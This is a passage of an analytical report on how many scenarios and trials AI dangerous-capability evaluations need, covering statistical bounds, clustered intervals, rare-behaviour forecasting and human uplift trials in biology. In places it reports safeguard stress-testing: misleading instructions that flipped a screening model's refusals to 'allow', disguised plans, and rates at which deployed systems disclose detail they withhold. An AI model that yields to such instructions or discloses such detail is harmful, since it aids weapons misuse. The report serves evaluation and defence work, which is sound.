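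The direction of the error also depends on the attacker. Novices are the most likely to fail in the laboratory, so a written test will tend to overestimate how much a model can help them. Trained scientists with a working laboratory have already overcome much of that obstacle, and they are better able to use specialised tools and spot a model's mistakes. A test of a model alone on written questions is therefore more likely to underestimate how much it can help them.

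## How many scenarios are enough

Neither Raman and colleagues nor the U.S. AI Safety Institute says how many scenarios are enough. Statisticians have methods for deciding how many tests are needed to estimate a rate, and some evaluators of AI systems use them. These methods work well for a defined set of similar cases, but they can't show how many scenarios would rule out a danger when no one has a full list of the threats.

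### What a run of failures shows

The simplest method is the rule of three. If an evaluator runs n independent random trials and sees no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. With 30 trials the bound is about 10%, and with 300 it is about 1%.

The rule's upper bound is the highest success rate at which an unbroken run of failures would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

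| Trials with no success | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

An evaluation needs ten times as many trials to make a bound ten times as tight. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested whether language models could tell stand-ins for toxins from harmless proteins. They point out that 100 harmless proteins are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a model that raised no false alarms on all 100 could still have a true rate of up to 2.95%.

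Even under ideal conditions, the rule limits only the share of scenarios in which a model could succeed. A coarse division of the CBRN range, with five agents or materials per weapon type, gives 1,920 scenarios. If evaluators drew 300 of them at random and the model failed every one, it might still succeed in about 1% of the full list, or 19 scenarios. But a capability threshold depends on whether the model can help in any relevant scenario. If only one of the 1,920 were dangerous, evaluators would have to test 1,824 of them to have a 95% chance of including it.

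### Why scenarios are not random trials

To draw scenarios at random, evaluators need a sampling frame, a list of the whole population, and no one has such a list for the misuse of AI models. Evaluators could draw tasks at random from a partial list, such as the 117 tasks in the Bacterial Biothreat Schema. The rule of three would then apply to that list, but it would not cover routes that the list leaves out. Ackerman and colleagues warn that attackers may have stronger ideological and personal motives to find such routes than benchmark writers do.

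In practice, experts choose the scenarios, and their choices can make a run of failures more or less reassuring than it would be in a random sample. If they pick the cases in which a model seems most likely to help, and it fails them all, it will probably fail many others too. If they pick cases that are easy to write or grade, the failures are weaker evidence. DRYLAB-Bench, for example, includes only scenarios for which public databases already held laboratory measurements. The rule of three can't correct for either kind of choice, because it uses only the number of trials.

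The rule also gives every scenario equal weight, although some would do far more harm than others. Suppose 99 scenarios on a list of 100 could each kill ten people, and the remaining one could kill a million. A random sample of 30 has a 70% chance of missing the deadliest one. Evaluators can reduce this problem by always testing the scenarios they consider worst, but then their sample is no longer random, so the simple bound doesn't apply to the whole list.

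### Questions that test the same thing

The rule of three assumes that each trial provides new information. Benchmark questions often don't, because several may depend on the same fact or skill. Ackerman and colleagues describe how one ability can determine a model's answers to 10 or 20 prompts. If 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions depend on one technique, a model that learns it could gain 20 points at once, which would wrongly suggest broad progress.

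The BioFirewall study is an extreme example of many test cases built from few scenarios. BioFirewall is a program that checks plans for editing human genomes and allows them, refuses them or sends them to a person for review. Ali and colleagues tested it on 288 legitimate research plans, and it refused none. If the plans were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of mistaken refusals would be 1.03%. But the team had generated all 288 from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of a gene. If each template counts as one trial, the upper bound is 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures and say that a general bound would require a separately assembled and properly sampled set of plans, not more variants of the same templates.

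Most benchmarks fall between these extremes, and evaluators can use clustered standard errors to allow for the overlap. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the test with a new sample. For a success rate p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A clustered standard error treats each group of related questions as the unit. If every scenario has the same number of questions, the evaluator averages the results within each scenario, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of scenarios.

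Clustering increases the standard error more when the answers within a scenario are more similar. With m questions per scenario and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the results are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance doesn't change. If every question in a scenario always has the same result, ρ is 1 and the m questions provide only as much information as one.

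*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) uses 24 expert-written scenarios across six areas of biomedical research, each worded in 20 ways, for a total of 480 prompts. It measures how often a deployed AI system discloses technical detail that it should withhold, so it tests safeguards more than capability.

Zhu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling scenarios. They drew 24 scenarios at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and kept all 20 prompts for each scenario together. They then recalculated the disclosure rate, repeated this 10,000 times, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The table compares the published intervals with those the ordinary formula gives if all 480 prompts are treated as independent.

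| System | Detailed disclosure | Interval if prompts were independent | Interval by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 6.6–11.7% | 3.1–16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 21.5% | 17.8–25.1% | 13.8–29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 32.4–41.0% | 24.8–49.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 44.7–53.6% | 43.3–54.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 59.7–68.3% | 54.6–73.1% |

For Gemini, the interval by scenario is 2.8 times as wide, so its 480 prompts provide about as much information as 61 independent ones. DeepSeek's interval is only about a quarter wider, so its prompts are equivalent to about 300 independent ones. The difference arises because DeepSeek's disclosure rate varied less across research areas, from 39% to 56%, while Gemini's ranged from 17.5% to 60%. An evaluator therefore can't work out a benchmark's effective size from its number of questions alone.

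Clustering can also change whether a difference is statistically significant. DeepSeek's disclosure rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than Gemini's. If the prompts were independent, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be less than 0.001. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two systems scenario by scenario and adjusted for the number of comparisons, the probability was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

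Adding scenarios would help much more than adding wordings. By the formula above, an unlimited number of wordings of the same 24 scenarios would raise the effective size of Gemini's test only from about 61 to about 66. Another 24 scenarios with 20 wordings each would roughly double the current size.

### Intervals for small samples

Evaluators often calculate a 95% interval as the observed success rate plus or minus about two standard errors. This works for large samples with both successes and failures, but it is unreliable when there are few trials or all the results are the same. If a model fails all 30 tests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the evaluators were certain that the model could never succeed. Resampling the results also gives an interval of zero width, because every sample drawn from 30 failures contains only failures.

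The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) avoids this by calculating which success rates are compatible with the observed count. The exact bounds for the rule of three are a special case. Ali and colleagues applied the method to a group of 248 verdicts, all correct, and reported an accuracy between 98.5% and 100%. They say resampling would have given exactly 100%, which a reader could mistake for evidence about future errors.

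The choice of method also noticeably changes the interval when results are mixed. In another test, Ali and colleagues added misleading instructions to plans that an AI model had already refused or flagged, and the model changed its verdict to "allow" in three of six trials. They resampled the trials and reported an interval of 17% to 83%. The exact method gives about 12% to 88%, and both intervals are too wide to show much about how often the model would change its verdict.

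An exact interval is valid even when the count is small, but it doesn't account for related questions. Both bounds for the 288 plans are exact and differ only in what counts as a trial. The evaluator has to decide that from knowledge of how the test was built.

### When an interval would mislead

Ali and colleagues report no confidence interval for one test. They reworded or disguised four plans that BioFirewall refuses, but all 46 attempts to get them approved failed. An exact calculation would give an upper bound of 6.3% on the success rate, but the team omits it because the attempts were "not a sample from an attack distribution". The team had written a fixed list of attempts, and the program always gives the same verdict on the same plan, so there was no random variation to measure.

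BioDisclose's scenarios aren't a random sample either, since experts wrote them. Its intervals still show how much each system's score might change with a different set of similar scenarios, which helps readers decide whether one system really discloses more than another. Zhu and colleagues state that the intervals do not cover all possible biomedical misuse.

The 46 attempts were meant to show whether an attacker could get a dangerous plan approved. A real attacker could try something not on the list, but a bound of 6.3% would suggest that the test had accounted for this. Similarly, a developer that claims its model is below a capability threshold can truthfully report that the model failed all of its scenarios, but a percentage bound would imply that those scenarios represented the untested ones.

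### Attackers who choose their route

The US government faced this problem when it tried to measure the risk of biological attacks. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a particular target, choosing a particular agent and acquiring it. The assessment multiplied these probabilities along each sequence of events and combined the results with estimates of the harm.

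A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the DHS bioterrorism risk assessment in 2008 and unanimously judged it unsuitable for managing risk. Five of its members summarised the objections that year in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures, even though terrorists pick the weapon and target that best serve their aims. According to the review volume from the National Academies, the estimated probabilities of terrorists' decisions also did not depend on how much harm an attack could do.

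Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes each threat look negligible. They say that if experts had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 this way, they would have arrived at a tiny probability. This argument is weaker than their point about choice, because an assessment with thousands of possible sequences has to give most of them small probabilities, and the total can still be correct. Keeping those probabilities fixed is a more serious error, because attackers would move towards whatever works.

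Suppose an attacker has ten possible routes, and a model gives a 50% chance of success on one of them and no chance on the others. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, while one who knows which route works succeeds 50% of the time. An average over the ten routes describes only the attacker who picks at random. The rule of three has the same limitation because it bounds the average success rate across a population of scenarios.

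The committee proposed three replacements: a decision model, a model in which attackers and defenders respond to each other in turn, and a game-theoretic model. All three calculate which actions would best achieve the terrorists' aims, so experts no longer have to guess how likely each action is. But the models still need a list of possible actions, so they don't account for scenarios missing from that list.

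Real attackers also have incomplete information. Parnell and colleagues describe them as choosing within the constraints they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, spent years on biological weapons before it used a chemical one. Evaluators will overestimate some risks if they assume a perfectly informed attacker, but will usually underestimate them if they assume one who chooses at random.

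### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time, and a popular model receives far more requests than any evaluator can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from a small test how dangerous the worst of a much larger number of requests would be.

The method estimates each request's probability of producing the harmful answer, which is often tiny but not zero, rather than recording only whether the request succeeded. In the paper's data, −ln(−ln p), where p is the highest probability among the requests, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The method fits this line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

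For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of success, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The straight line then predicts about 0.56% for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 2.1% for the most dangerous in 100,000. An evaluator who counted only successes would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 requests, and so had no sign of the increase.

Many small probabilities can add up to a large one. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the overall risk could be high even though no single request was likely to work.

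"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written requests for each. The method used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would get a harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results. Underestimates are the more serious error because they give developers false confidence.

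Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by so much that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that checked for useful instructions in any wording, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

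The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those the model will receive after release, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, and that people may find new uses for a model as its capabilities change. They suggest collecting requests from earlier use or a small trial release, which would make the test more realistic but would still miss kinds of misuse that had not yet appeared.

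The forecasts therefore deal with the number of requests within a scenario, not the number of scenarios. A thousand requests about one substance may help predict what happens with 100,000 requests about it, but they can't help predict what happens with a substance that none of them mention.

Jones and colleagues compare their approach with a deliberate search for requests that produce the harmful behaviour. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, but it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kinds of request. They suggest that developers weigh the two approaches against each other because they depend on different assumptions.

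### More participants or more scenarios

Raman and colleagues list the number of participants and the number of scenarios as separate requirements. In an uplift trial, recruiting more participants makes the estimate more precise for the scenario tested, while adding scenarios shows whether the result holds in others.

Meeting one requirement also leaves fewer people for the other. Suppose 10% of participants succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one, an uplift of 10 percentage points. The table shows the approximate 95% interval for trials of different sizes, and whether the result would fall below an illustrative threshold of 15 points.

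| People in each group | 95% interval for uplift | Estimate below 15? | Upper end below 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −12 to 32 points | Yes | No |
| 200 | 3 to 17 points | Yes | No |
| 400 | 5 to 14.9 points | Yes | Yes |

With 400 people in total, researchers could run one scenario with 200 in each group or ten scenarios with 20 in each group. The ten small trials would cover more of the threat model, but each trial's confidence interval would be about three times as wide.

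The last two columns show two tests that Raman and colleagues let developers choose between. One requires the average uplift to be below the threshold, and the other requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. The choice matters most for small trials. A model whose true uplift is exactly at the threshold will pass the first test about half the time, however many people take part, but will pass the second only about 2.5% of the time.

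Comparing the upper end of the interval with the threshold also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because a small trial will rarely produce a low enough upper limit. Raman and colleagues say that if the interval includes the threshold, the developer should do more work with a larger sample. The disadvantage is that a harmless model can fail only because the trial was too small, and a larger trial is expensive.

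Raman and colleagues also warn against treating every statistically significant result as intolerable. A large enough trial can detect an increase that is real but too small to matter, and developers would have less reason to run sensitive tests if any detectable effect counted against them. They suggest treating a small increase as a reason to investigate further.

Neither test accounts for scenarios outside the trial, so a developer can pass the stricter test even if its model provides far more uplift in a scenario the trial didn't include.

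### Screening first and red teaming later

Evaluators can also save money by reserving the most thorough tests for the models that need them. *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes that developers first run an open benchmark, then bring in expert red teamers only if the score suggests high dual-use potential. Four of the paper's five authors later worked on the recommendations of Raman and colleagues.

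Medical screening works in a similar way, with a cheap test for many people followed by an expensive one for those with a worrying result. When most models are harmless, this arrangement can avoid a lot of unnecessary red-teaming. The red team can correct the benchmark's false alarms, but it never sees a dangerous model that scored low, so no one corrects that error.

Suppose that 100 models each have one dangerous capability, and that for 80 of them it lies in an area the benchmark covers. If the benchmark flags 90% of those 80 and none of the others, 72 models go to the red team. If the red team recognises 90% of the dangerous capabilities in those models, it finds about 65. A perfect red team would find only 72. If the benchmark covered every area with the same accuracy, it would flag 90 models, and the original red team would find 81.

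Abilities overlap, so a model that is dangerous in an untested area may also score highly in a tested one. A high score leads to red teaming, and the red team can look beyond the benchmark's topics. The greatest risk comes from a model that scores low on everything the benchmark measures but has one dangerous ability it doesn't test. Even if the benchmark includes the dangerous task, a low average can hide complete competence at it, so the model may not be red-teamed.

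Developers can lower the score that triggers red teaming, which catches more of the models that would narrowly escape it but costs more. A lower trigger doesn't help with a weapon type that the screening questions don't cover. Screening the strongest models for biological capabilities is also becoming less useful because so many of them now score highly. Even Reflection's open-weight Beam beat the expert average on all four biology sets that have one, so a trigger set at expert level would send it to the red team whichever set was used. Screening can still save money with weaker models, but it may not for chemical weapons, where the public benchmark is small and has no expert score to set the trigger by.

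## What human trials sampled and what they found

Uplift trials are expensive to run, so each one covers very few scenarios. Most have tested one kind of person on one task or a few related ones, and nearly all published trials concern biology.

### The first trials, in 2024

In one of the earliest human trials, published by RAND in January 2024, Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three people to plan a large-scale biological attack. The teams worked on four fictional situations, which differed in the attackers' aims and resources, and each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. For each situation, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and one of two language models. Experts then graded the plans for viability and found serious flaws in all of them. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored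 slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The study had only one team for each combination of situation and tool, so it could not show whether a model helped in one situation but not in another. The teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. Participants answered written questions on five stages of a biological attack. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild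 at most.

Both trials tested planning, with no laboratory work, and used models from 2023. Their null results are now mainly of historical interest, although OpenAI's trial is still one of the few to give experts and less experienced people the same tasks.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of novices in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience took part between June and August 2025. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

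Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know who had used a model.

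| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

The models made no significant difference on the main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Cell culture was the strongest exception, since people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. But the P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and the clearest result excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

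The pooled estimate combines all five tasks. The researchers added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" and notes signs of modest help.

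How much the null result rules out depends on how one expresses the effect. As a ratio, the benefit could still be substantial, because only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is more informative in percentage points. The published counts give a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 7 points for the difference. When GovAI estimated the risk from lone attackers, it assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus by 10 points. These models probably did not produce a rise that large on these tasks in eight weeks.

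The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

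A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar outcome. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a test peptide, with either a reasoning model or only the internet. Those with the model tended to do better, but with ten people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

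### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for Active Site's result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing laboratory work. Another is that the models gave them bad advice. The difference matters because better models would correct bad advice much sooner than they would make up for a lack of practical skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, the only one of the five tasks in which the model group did not have the higher success rate. Participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which needs no laboratory skill.

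In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. That suggested that most of them had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed which pieces they had actually used:

- 60 people requested materials;
- 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt;
- 29 of those also used a suitable method;
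- 12 succeeded.

Only 29 people could therefore have succeeded at the hands-on stage, and 12 of them (41%) did. Measured against all 56, the success rate was 21%. If good advice had put all 60 in a position to succeed at that stage and the same 41% had done so, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have made some other mistake later.

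Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, though it doesn't show what novices would do with the advice. Before the reanalysis came out, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

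How participants used the models probably mattered too. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet-only group grew more convinced that models would have helped.

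Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a protection. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result partly supports their view, since more than half of the novices managed this supposedly difficult task with only the internet. The very low completion rate for the full workflow is evidence against it, although wrong advice may explain some of that rate in the model group.

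### Trials on paper and at the computer

Trials without laboratory work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding or design task with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants could also use.

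Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63–6.87). Novices with models also beat experts with internet access on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting the best available answers.

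Expressing improvement as a multiple can also make a modest level of skill sound impressive. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the trial, reports that average accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. Six of the eight task sets also relied on the same ten participants. Their many answers give a fairly precise picture of those ten people, but a less certain one of novices in general.

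Writing a protocol, a set of instructions that an expert can check for errors, is a test that falls between a quiz and laboratory work. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with non-experts using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the change in the success rate depends on the rate without a model. If 10% had succeeded without a model, about 34% would have succeeded with one, and if 50% had succeeded without a model, about 82% would have succeeded with one.

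To test its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD biologists with no weapons expertise 16 hours to write complete instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for ten people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group earned about 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for six people who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

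No one produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors. Mythos Preview gave significant uplift but did not meet the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable result, an average below 1.8 critical errors. In five runs without a person, the model averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the biologists who used it.

Anthropic's other human trials were smaller, and most had no comparison group. Ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic replaced the individuals with five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps.

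In the same round of tests, Anthropic ran one of the few published chemical trials. Ten PhD chemists worked independently, seven with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. The model group's uplift was mostly moderate, and Anthropic called its advantage over the other group significant but gave no confidence interval. The model group's plans looked plausible on paper but faced practical obstacles that the model couldn't solve.

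Reflection's November 2026 trial involved 20 novices and one pathogen, and found no statistically significant difference between Beam and Kimi K3. If ten people used each model, four successes against none would still not be significant on a standard two-sided test. Because the trial compared one model with another, even a large version that found no difference would not show how much either model helps novices.

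### Which differences the trials can explain

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 12 teams of three | Attack planning, four situations | Two models from 2023 | Internet | No significant effect |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written questions, five stages | GPT-4 | Internet | Small gains, not significant |
| Active Site | 153 novices | Laboratory workflow | Mid-2025 models | Internet | 5.2% against 6.6% |
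| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | One laboratory task | A reasoning model | Internet | Too small to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight computer-based sets | Mostly mid-2025 models | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Written protocol | 2025 or earlier | Internet | 4.7 times the odds |
| Anthropic, protocol | 28 PhD biologists | Written protocol | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Internet | 64% of marks against 37% |
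| Anthropic, chemical | 10 PhD chemists | Written plan | Mythos 5 | Internet | Moderate uplift |
| Reflection | 20 novices | One high-harm pathogen | Beam | Kimi K3 | Not significant |

The difference in tasks is the most likely reason for the gap between the Active Site result and that of Zhang and colleagues. Both trials tested novices with models of about the same age, but only one required laboratory work. However, some of the computer-based participants had experience evaluating language models, and accuracy on a question is a less demanding measure than finishing a workflow. Active Site's data allow a closer comparison because the same people seemed to gain more in cell culture than in DNA assembly. But participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, so task difficulty is confounded with those choices.

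There is less evidence about how participants' expertise affects the results. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found that people with more expertise and more skill at eliciting the model's capabilities got more from Mythos 5. These results suggest that a trial limited to novices may miss help that a model could give trained scientists. None of the trials in the table put trained scientists in a laboratory, so they can't show whether the pattern would hold there.

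Newer models do not always produce better results in these trials. Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors on Anthropic's protocol task, one fewer than a later group using Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the gap, but with ten people in each group it may also be chance. The improvement with Mythos Preview is consistent with a stronger model, but a difference of about two errors between small groups does not reliably measure progress.

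Two more Anthropic exercises show how unstable the results of such small tests are. Biologists worked with AI specialists to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, to test whether generalists with a model could match plant disease specialists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Three months later, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. In each exercise, a much better or worse performance by one team could have reversed the result.

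Sample size explains some of the differences in statistical significance, but the number of participants who succeed also matters. Active Site's trial had nearly three times as many participants as Zhang and colleagues' trial, but its ratio was less certain because so few of them completed the task. An easier task or a longer trial would have produced more successes to compare.

### How far a null result reaches

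The Active Site result applies most directly to novices working alone with mid-2025 models in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. It probably extends to other people with similarly little experience attempting equally long procedures. But if a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, a trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that removes some obstacles but not all. The results for individual steps suggest that the models removed some obstacles.

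Some of the trial's conditions made the work harder than it would be for a real attacker, and others made it easier. Participants could not study the tasks between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, but Active Site provided the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial's report says that its results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

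A finding that novices gained little is weak evidence about trained scientists and teams, who have skills that the participants lacked.

The null result is also weak evidence about other weapon types. In June 2026, the experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons for Anthropic rated its help higher than the typical biology expert did. None of the trials in the table tested radiological or nuclear weapons.

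Even a trial that lets participants choose the weapon may cover few scenarios. All five of Anthropic's three-person teams chose the same main class of agent, so their plans are five attempts at roughly one scenario. The gaps that graders found in those plans give little information about the classes that no team chose.

A member of the Active Site research team, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), draws broader conclusions from the result. The trial directly tested only one threat model, but the researcher thinks it is informative about many others, partly because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. That is a fair reason to lower one's general estimate of what mid-2025 models could do. It can't show that any particular untested scenario is safe, because benchmark scores don't capture attackers' differing skills and equipment.

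The forecasters also treated the trial as partial evidence. After they learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the model group finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet-only group, and the median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore have roughly doubled the forecasters' initial estimate, presumably because they thought a novice would face many other obstacles to causing an outbreak.

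Null results also go out of date quickly. Developers released four frontier models during the Active Site trial, and a developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. Most of the Active Site trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

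Adding a scenario with a new weapon type or a more skilled attacker requires new tasks, new safety reviews and different participants. A METR author expects trials of expert teams working on novel weapons to be substantially harder to run, because such teams are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure against which to judge their success.

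## What developers disclose about coverage and how they decide without full coverage

Each test covers only a few scenarios, so developers have to decide whether to release a model while many scenarios remain untested. Outsiders can judge that decision only if they know which scenarios the developer left out and why it considered the omission acceptable. Some company policies and laws call for this information, but mostly in general terms.

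### A case for leaving threat models untested

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained one of the strictest public commitments on coverage. Before concluding that a model was well below a capability threshold, Anthropic had to map the most likely and consequential threat models and make "a compelling case" that no untested threat model posed "a substantial amount of risk".

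Raman and colleagues ask developers to sample enough scenarios, whereas this policy required Anthropic to explain why the scenarios it left out did not matter. Anthropic could leave out a scenario if, for example, it could show that the attacker would be unable to obtain the materials regardless of the model's output. If it could not justify an omission, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

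Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the case was good enough. Under the policy, they were to seek comments from inside and outside the company and share a decision to deploy with the board.

While this version was in force, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria. The team, from SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

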